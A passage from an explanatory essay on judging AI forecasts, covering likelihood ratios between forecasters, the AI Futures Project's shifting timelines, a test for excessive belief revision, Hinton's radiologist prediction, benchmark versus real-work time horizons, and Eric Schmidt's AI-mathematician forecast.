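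Alexander's own forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is a good model of how to present a spread of outcomes. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### Comparing two forecasters after the event

Once an outcome is known, the ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave it shows how far to shift trust from one to the other. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The ratio is about 3.7, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1.

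If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have gained almost nothing over the experts, because both groups expected that outcome. The experts had given it 91.4% and the superforecasters 97.7%, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio also doesn't show whether the winner did well. A forecaster who had given gold a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by nearly 6 to 1.

The same division works for dates. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an automated coder would arrive by November 2027, and Lifland, by interpolation, about 16%, so an arrival by then would favour Kokotajlo by a ratio of about 3. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that none would have arrived by April 2030, and Lifland nearly 50%, so that outcome would favour Lifland by a ratio of about 5. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, neither forecast can be scored.

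An outcome can help show which forecaster is better only if they gave it different probabilities. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores for 2025, so the actual score is some evidence about their longer-range views. But a person may instead expect AGI late because they think high test scores mean little. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If both predict the same scores, the scores can't show whose date for AGI is better.

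### Spreads that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose a vague forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each of the next 50 years, and a bold one gives it a 60% chance of arriving within three years. If AGI arrives within three years, the bold forecaster gave that outcome ten times as much probability, 60% against 6%. If it doesn't, the vague forecaster gave that outcome more probability, but only 2.35 times as much, 94% against 40%. The vague forecaster can then still truthfully say that AGI may come in any of the remaining 47 years.

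A sceptic is right that a very wide spread is hard to refute. Lifland's 80% range includes arrival in 2028, 2040 or 2065, so he should get little credit merely because the true date falls within it. But the width doesn't make the spread dishonest, since a forecaster who really doesn't know would be overconfident if he gave a narrower range.

The forecasters have a decent reason for their long tails. A model's spread covers uncertainty about its inputs but not the chance that the whole model is wrong. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80% in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025. The old model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and the group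 later found several.

Most people seem to err in the other direction, giving ranges that are too narrow. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They were supposed to answer with ranges that each had a 90% chance of containing the true value. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* that at most half of the respondents' ranges for this question could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

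He could know this two years early because ranges that don't overlap can't all be right. If three people answer 20–40%, 50–70% and 80–95%, at most one of them can be right. For 90% of a group to be right, some value must fall inside 90% of their ranges. On the contest question, no value fell inside more than half of the ranges.

Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of "0 to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad. The respondents had chosen to visit one researcher's website, so they may not be typical. We also can't tell from the result which of them were overconfident, since someone who gave a narrow range may have known the answer.

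Still, it gives a reader a rough idea of how much to widen a range from a forecaster without a track record. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time must be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

### How the AI Futures dates moved

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. The size of these moves is easy to misjudge because the group also changed which milestone it emphasised. Besides the automated coder, it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task.

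| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
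| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group published Lifland's dates of 2035 and 2032 for two different things, but someone who skipped the second column might think his forecast had moved three years earlier in a single month.

The delay in 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year delay in one version of the forecast. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up progress before it could fully automate coding. The group had previously failed to account for diminishing returns as research gets harder, and had assumed that AI would help more in the meantime, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, and accounting for the computing power needed for experiments added another. Only about seven months came from slower-than-expected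 growth in time horizons.

The April 2026 revision was based more on new data. The AI Futures Project had estimated that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. After newer models were tested, Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Coding agents had also become far more popular, and Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion.

The most abrupt change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that report to derive the 1.7-fold speed-up, which had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

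That is a bad miss on the quantity that matters most to their forecasts. A rival who had given it 20% would have gained on Kokotajlo by at least 5 to 1. However, the 4% was the chance that the *true* speed-up would be that large. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error, so the chance of an estimate that high must have been greater. Other specialists were surprised too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, so the information was available to anyone who believed the company.

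To get new dates, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimated speed-up. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these futures was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This method applies Bayes' rule by simulation, and it is sound if the model is sound. But the model had given the remaining futures a very low probability, which is also a reason to doubt the model. The group looked for what had gone wrong with it but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

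### Do such swings discredit a forecaster?

A forecaster who never changes a date isn't necessarily better than one who does. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. His forecast may turn out to be excellent, but AI has changed a great deal since then, and someone responding to all of those changes would probably have revised the date at some point.

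Augenblick and Rabin give a test for whether someone changes their estimates too much that doesn't require knowing what the right estimate was. It uses the person's probability *p* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. *Uncertainty* is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

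The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

Today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, so p − q averages zero, and the whole right-hand side does too.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working version of Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives an example with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

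Now take someone whose estimate that AGI will arrive by some date goes from 50% to 30%, then to 60%, then to 75%:

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 60% to 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.06 |

This person moved about two and a half times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify on average, but even a perfect reasoner will often move more than this when the news happens to conflict. The step from 50% to 30% is uninformative, because the formula gives zero excess for any move that starts at 50%. Most of the excess comes from the single jump from 30% to 60%, which one good piece of evidence could explain.

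Augenblick and Rabin show that when a question starts at 50% and eventually gets an answer, a Bayesian's total movement will exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Our forecaster would have to jump between 30% and 60% about 15 times to reach even the lower figure.

Testing a forecaster's whole record is more practical. The paper's rule of thumb is to have at least 3 units of movement in total, which would take about 20 paths like this one. The paper examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the tendency appears to be a lasting trait.

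The test doesn't work directly on dates. If a forecaster gives 51% to dates around 2028 and 49% to dates around 2060, then moves two percentage points from the early group to the late one, the median jumps by 32 years, although the forecaster has hardly changed their mind. Augenblick and Rabin prove something similar for averages: unless we know how uncertain a person was, no sequence of their averages can rule out that they were updating as a Bayesian would. A three-year swing therefore means less from Lifland, whose spread covers decades, than from someone who claimed to know the date to within a year.

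The test can be applied to the AI Futures swings by turning them into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2028. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so his estimate was around 50%. Suppose it had fallen to 20% by January 2026 (a guess) and was back at 50% in November, the middle of the range the authors gave. His movement would be 0.18, with no fall in uncertainty. That looks poor, but it is far below 1.31.

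It also isn't suspicious in itself that he ended up no surer than he began. A member of the group wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that another year of data should reduce the group's uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress looks slow, the remaining probability spreads out over many later years.

Other people's estimates swung in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. In 2026 he moved back towards faster progress, partly because AI could do much longer software tasks than he had expected if the results were easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts AI's time horizon on such tasks at about 20 times the one METR measures; he had expected 4 times. This makes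 it more likely that real news caused the swings, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo cited a conversation with Greenblatt when he moved his own date in August 2025.

There is better evidence that the date Kokotajlo gave at the end of 2025 was too late. He wrote that December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to be earlier. If he expected that on average, he should have moved his date already. He also said he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates. Within about three months, he moved his median for the automated coder more than a year earlier.

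Lifland's older forecasts show a steadier drift. His median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. He at first discounted early dates because people who work on AI safety are unusually likely to believe in them. This suspicion was reasonable, but he seems to have given it up too slowly. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two of the changes.

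Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their estimates too much after each ordinary model release and too little after a highly informative measurement.

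In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that people should have made many of November's revisions months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the trend in METR's tests implies.

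### What to ask, and what would settle it

When a forecaster names a year, a listener should first find out which event the year refers to and whether it is a mode or a median. It also helps to ask for the dates by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% and a 90% chance, and for the chance that it never happens. The forecaster should also say whether the dates allow for governments slowing AI development, and what the dates were a year ago.

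It helps to ask a forecaster both how likely an event is by a given year and by what year it reaches a given probability. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave very different answers depending on which question they were asked. If a forecaster's two answers disagree, the spread is less settled than it looks.

The most useful question to ask a forecaster is probably what they expect to see in the next six months if the early dates are right, and what they expect if the late dates are. Without an answer, nobody can do much to check a spread that runs to 2070 until decades have passed.

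Whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 may be only weak evidence about which of the people now arguing about it forecast better. If one forecaster gives it 60% and Mowshowitz gives it, say, 45%, its arrival would favour the first by only 1.3 to 1. The ratio would be 12 to 1 against someone who had given it 5%. People could also argue for months over whether it had arrived, since a company is unlikely to test this by dismissing all its human researchers.

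Forecasts of nearer-term measurements would show sooner which of these forecasters is more accurate. Naam and the AI Futures Project evidently expect different results from OpenAI's data on real tasks. If both published their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for next June's figure and a few dozen other quantities, a reader could count how often the true values fell inside each side's ranges, and divide the probability one side had given those values by the probability the other had given them. Carlini's respondents have already made their forecasts, and the answers to their questions about 2027 will start to come in next year.

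## Forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of what it will change

A *capability forecast* is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, and an *impact forecast* is one about what AI will change in jobs, economic growth, politics or daily life. Many startling predictions combine the two, but a forecaster's good record on capability is weak evidence of skill at predicting impact.

In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make modest discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. This forecast was too cautious, since AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems by November 2026. OpenAI's post *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) also recalled how strange it felt when chatbots passed the popular version of the Turing test and "not much about the world changed".

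Individual forecasters have also had mixed results. Aschenbrenner did better on technology than on governments, Kokotajlo did better on AI models than on propaganda, and Amodei's 90% forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic than elsewhere. All three knew AI research well, but that knowledge helps little in predicting what voters, hospitals or banks will do. Impact forecasts can also be too cautious, as when panels repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

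### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the whole passage.

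Hinton made a capability forecast about reading scans, and his advice implied an impact forecast about jobs. The capability forecast has largely come true, though it took closer to ten years than five. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that humans would not. Somebody therefore has to check for these rare errors.

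The impact forecast failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The economist Christoph Herpfer told the same magazine that the number of active American radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years, with a huge shortage remaining. Some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month, and these would probably be longer if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice.

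Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. One reason was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read each scan faster, which lowers the cost, so hospitals do more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of it on a former student who didn't much like people and had found work only interpreting scans. Most radiologists also check findings against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and discuss the results.

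The number of radiologists needed depends on both how much of their work AI does and how many scans are ordered. Suppose reading scans takes 60% of radiologists' time and AI halves it. Each scan then needs 30% less of their time, so 43% more scans would keep the same number of radiologists busy. If AI did all the reading, keeping them busy would take two and a half times as many scans as before. So the profession's growth so far doesn't guarantee that it will keep growing. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

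Cheaper scans are probably not the whole explanation either. If the radiologist's reading makes up 30% of a scan's price, halving that cost lowers the price by only 15%, which would be unlikely to lead to 43% more scans on its own. An ageing population has also raised demand. Where patients already wait weeks, faster reading lets hospitals do more scans even if the price stays the same.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). That is a fair defence of his forecast about scans. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if the jobs were going to disappear too. A listener in 2016 should have given a lot of weight to Hinton's opinion of neural networks and very little to his opinion of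 hospital staffing.

### Where are the growth and the job losses?

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania made a similar argument about AI as a whole. He accepts that people who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", but thinks this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling, and asks where the growth and job losses are. In April, The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* had reported only anecdotal evidence that AI was destroying jobs outside the technology industry. Slow adoption can't fully explain the lack of disruption, because people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

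Defenders of the bold forecasters reply that most of them never predicted large economic effects by now. What the forecasters wrote mostly supports this:

- Kokotajlo's 2021 essay expected no visible effect on growth by 2026. In *AI 2027*, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the drastic changes come later.
- Cotra's 2020 report expected transformative AI only around 2050.
- Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, so his deadline is 2030.
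- Anthropic has published three economic scenarios. In the most extreme, annual growth reaches 15% and nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*.

The most alarming recent statements are also about the future. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The six months end next spring, so the forecast can't be scored yet.

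Some company leaders promised that AI agents would transform work in 2025. They were wrong, and they can't reply that their predictions aren't due yet. Other forecasters can, but predictions that aren't due yet can't count as successes, so these forecasters have almost no track record on large economic effects.

The lack of a clear economic effect from AI by 2026 is weak evidence against a transformation later. Suppose people who expect a transformation by 2035 would have given an 85% chance of seeing no clear effect by now, and people who expect none would have given 98%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.87, which lowers a 30% estimate of a transformation by 2035 to 27%. The same evidence would count much more against a forecast of mass unemployment by 2026.

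Large effects may also take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that organisations change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. Their view doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that people who had moved towards this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

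How much AI raises economic growth also depends on the size of the industries it transforms. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%, or about 1.8% a year over ten years. The same article says that Amodei has predicted growth of 10–15% a year. Growth that fast would require AI to transform work such as construction and care as well, or to keep multiplying output in the industries it does reach.

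### Tests and real work

One critic answered Hanania by arguing that exponential growth in several measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizons, implies drastic change soon. Hanania replied in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* with a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues that such tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

On METR's newer and harder tasks, public AI models succeed half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Naam instead used AI companies' records of their own staff's work to estimate how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time. He found about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, about 16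 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks in two groups, based on how long the tasks would take a person. A rough calculation turns these rates into time horizons by treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles.

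| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than on METR's tests but still very fast. The 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, but Naam also found slow growth at 80%. Both sides can support their case with the same company's data, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

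Much of the gap between 27 hours and 2.2 hours may come from whom the researchers timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports times for skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert who already knows the subject might need as little as a tenth of the time. A task rated at 27 hours by METR could then take an OpenAI researcher less than three hours, close to the estimate from OpenAI's data. But a factor of ten is too small to explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success.

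Those larger gaps may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that AI has hardly more difficulty with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, an agent with a 16-minute horizon is not much less capable than one with a 30-minute horizon. But then a small gain in ability should have moved the horizon through that whole range, so it is odd that it grew so little. One explanation is that agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions. Naam tried to correct for this and says the correction doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

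The pace of METR's trend is better established than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

OpenAI's figures have weaknesses too. An AI system judged whether the tasks had succeeded, at least in the company's first report in September. OpenAI also found in that report that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)). The figures would understate agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder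 work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick work that suits agents.

Agents are also much better at some parts of a job than others. At OpenAI, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a January note, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. An employer can't replace a worker with an agent that does only part of the job well unless someone else does the rest.

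Even inside OpenAI, a large change in how people work has not yet produced an equally large change in results. Agents went from doing half a day's work per researcher each day to doing 5.7 days' worth. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. Some of the benefit may come later, because new research takes time to reach finished models. METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic.

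### Splitting a claim into three parts

A reader can separate these questions by splitting a startling claim into a capability, a speed of adoption and an effect. For example, Hinton said in the same 2026 interview that demand for call centres is less elastic than demand for scans, and that AI will replace all the people who work in them. The interviewer disagreed. He had heard from people who build AI for customer service that when it handles simple requests, such as resetting a password, workers spend longer on the remaining calls.

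Hinton gave no date, so suppose the claim is that the number of American call-centre workers will halve by the end of 2031. The probabilities below are only for illustration:

| Part | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will AI be able to handle most calls as well as an average worker by the end of 2028? | 90% |
| Adoption | If so, will companies let it handle most calls by the end of 2031? | 50% |
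| Effect | If both happen, will the number of workers have halved by then? | 40% |

The product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. The number of workers could also halve without the first two conditions both holding, for instance if companies move the jobs abroad. If the chance of that is 4% in the remaining 55% of cases, it adds about two percentage points, for a total of about 20%.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier parts have happened. A reader who gives the effect a low number because companies may be slow to adopt AI is counting that doubt twice. The estimate can also come out too low if the reader is reluctant to use high numbers. Someone who never gives a part more than 80% can't get above about 51% for three parts combined.

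Splitting the claim shows which news should change the estimate. If a new model proves that AI can handle the calls, the first number rises to 100%, but the product rises only from 18% to 20%. If companies start letting AI handle most of their calls, the product rises to 40%. The same proof would matter far more to someone who had given the capability a 10% chance, because their product would rise tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

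### Data that would settle the dispute

AI companies could do the most to settle the argument about tests by collecting several hundred real tasks, asking experienced staff to do them, and running every new model on the same set. This would stop changes in what researchers delegate from affecting the results. If agents kept improving on long tasks while still failing a fifth of the short ones, Naam would be right that reliability is holding them back. METR could also pay people who already know a project to do its tasks, to measure how much of the gap comes from timing newcomers.

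The most useful data on jobs would track one occupation at a time. In radiology, researchers would need to know how many scans hospitals do, how much of a radiologist's time each one takes, and how many scans no human reads. If the time per scan fell sharply and the number of radiologists kept growing, Hinton's explanation about demand would look right. If the time per scan hardly fell, the number of radiologists would not yet be evidence of how labor-saving AI affects jobs.

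Elon Musk expects AI to raise American growth above 4% in 2027, The Korea Times reports. The official figure will be out in early 2028, but it will be hard to interpret because building data centres adds to national income before anybody uses them. Economists would have to separate that spending from what people produce with AI.

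## Two startling forecasts worked through

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, predicted that AI would probably produce world-class mathematicians within a year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Schmidt's deadline has passed and the group's has not. A listener can put both forecasts through the same steps:

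1. Restate the claim so that people who disagree about it could agree on whether it came true.
2. Choose a prior from how often similar claims come true.
3. Ask how likely the speaker was to say it if it were false.
4. Test the reasoning, especially the step with the least evidence behind it.
5. Read the detail and the spread of dates.
6. Count how many independent sources there are.
7. Write down what would raise or lower the estimate, and by when.

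The priors and likelihood ratios below, and everything calculated from them, are the author's estimates. Other reasonable people would choose differently, so the tables also show a sceptical set and a generous set.

### What Schmidt predicted

In an episode of the podcast Moonshots released on 17 July 2025, Schmidt said he thought it likely that people would see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based", according to *2025 in AI predictions*. That made the deadline 17 July 2026, or some weeks earlier if the year runs from the recording. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

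The phrase "world-class mathematician" has at least three readings:

| Reading | What would have to happen by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Research result | AI finds, largely by itself, a proof or counterexample that specialists consider important |
| Millennium problem | AI solves one of the Millennium Prize Problems, largely by itself |
| Whole job | AI chooses problems, builds theories and explains them as well as a leading mathematician |

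In the transcript from Moonshots (2025), Schmidt had just said that computers were about to take over most mathematical tasks, a claim that goes beyond one good proof but falls short of the whole job. Producing a research result is the weakest reading that still fits the words "world-class". A person could sensibly give that reading a 30% chance and the whole job 1%. Two people who argue about "AI mathematicians" without choosing a reading may not actually disagree.

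### What a listener knew in July 2025

The prior for the Millennium problem can start from AI researchers' views. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. If the chance is the same every year, a median date 29 years away implies a chance of about 2.4% a year. AI Impacts published the answers after July 2025, but specialists asked that month would probably have given similar dates. The author's prior is 2%.

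Nobody had a comparable figure for the research result. AI had not yet produced such a result, and startling one-year forecasts usually fail, but scores on hard mathematics tests were rising quickly. The author's prior is 10%.

Within days of the podcast, OpenAI and Google announced that their models had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains why this did not prove that research results were close, because Olympiad problems have known answers and research problems are open. Still, a gold-medal performance that summer was more likely if research results were one year away than if they were twenty years away. If the chances were 60% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3.

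Schmidt's own words deserve a smaller ratio, because he would quite likely have said them even if the forecast were wrong. He had already predicted in April 2025 that AI agents would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He also invests in AI, and he described his view as the "San Francisco consensus", meaning what people who work on AI there believe. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) quotes him telling a Paris audience that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true".

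But on the podcast he also said the consensus dates for superintelligence were probably off by a factor of one and a half or two. If he had applied the same correction to his one-year forecast for mathematics, it would have become 18 to 24 months, with a deadline between January and July 2027. Leaving it at one year suggests he was more confident about mathematics, though he may just have been speaking off the cuff.

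Schmidt supported his forecast by calling mathematics and programming "scale-free", because an AI system can practise them more by using more electricity, without sensors or data from the real world. The argument is sound but limited. A computer program can check a formal proof, so a model can attempt huge numbers of proofs and learn from the ones that work. This supports the first two readings much better than the third, because no program can check whether a question was worth asking. The forecast had the least evidence for the step from solving hard problems with known answers to producing new ideas. Todd also doubted that step, and in July 2025 there was little data to prove him wrong.

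The forecast had almost no detail. "Likely" means more than 50%, but Schmidt gave only one date, so nobody could tell whether a delay until 2035 would have surprised him.

His prediction also wasn't independent of the Olympiad result. The companies that won gold were part of the consensus he was passing on, so a listener who knew about the medals already had some of his evidence. His prediction might justify a ratio of 2 on its own, but the author would give it 1.5 after the Olympiad.

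| Author's estimates | Prior | Ratio for Olympiad gold | Ratio for Schmidt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research result, sceptical | 3% | 2 | 1.2 | 7% |
| Research result, central | 10% | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Research result, generous | 20% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Millennium problem, sceptical | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Millennium problem, central | 2% | 3 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Millennium problem, generous | 5% | 4 | 2 | 30% |

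In the central rows, the Olympiad does most of the work. Without Schmidt, the estimates would have been 25% and 6%.

A listener who gave the forecast a 33% chance could have set two checkpoints. If research results were coming, AI should probably have solved at least a minor open problem by itself by the end of 2025, and one worth publishing in a good journal by the spring of 2026. If AI had missed both, the listener would have had good reason to lower the estimate to 10% or less well before the deadline.

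### How it turned out

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. On the weakest reading of Schmidt's forecast, it came true about two months before its deadline.

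On 19 July 2026, two days after the deadline, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so on the Millennium reading, the forecast missed by less than eight weeks.

OpenAI released more results on 6 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, all from one model and covering 90 problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. One result tightened the known bounds around the Riemann hypothesis so much that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich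 said it would have won a human an instant Fields Medal. It did not prove the hypothesis itself, but the full proof followed in November, as djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

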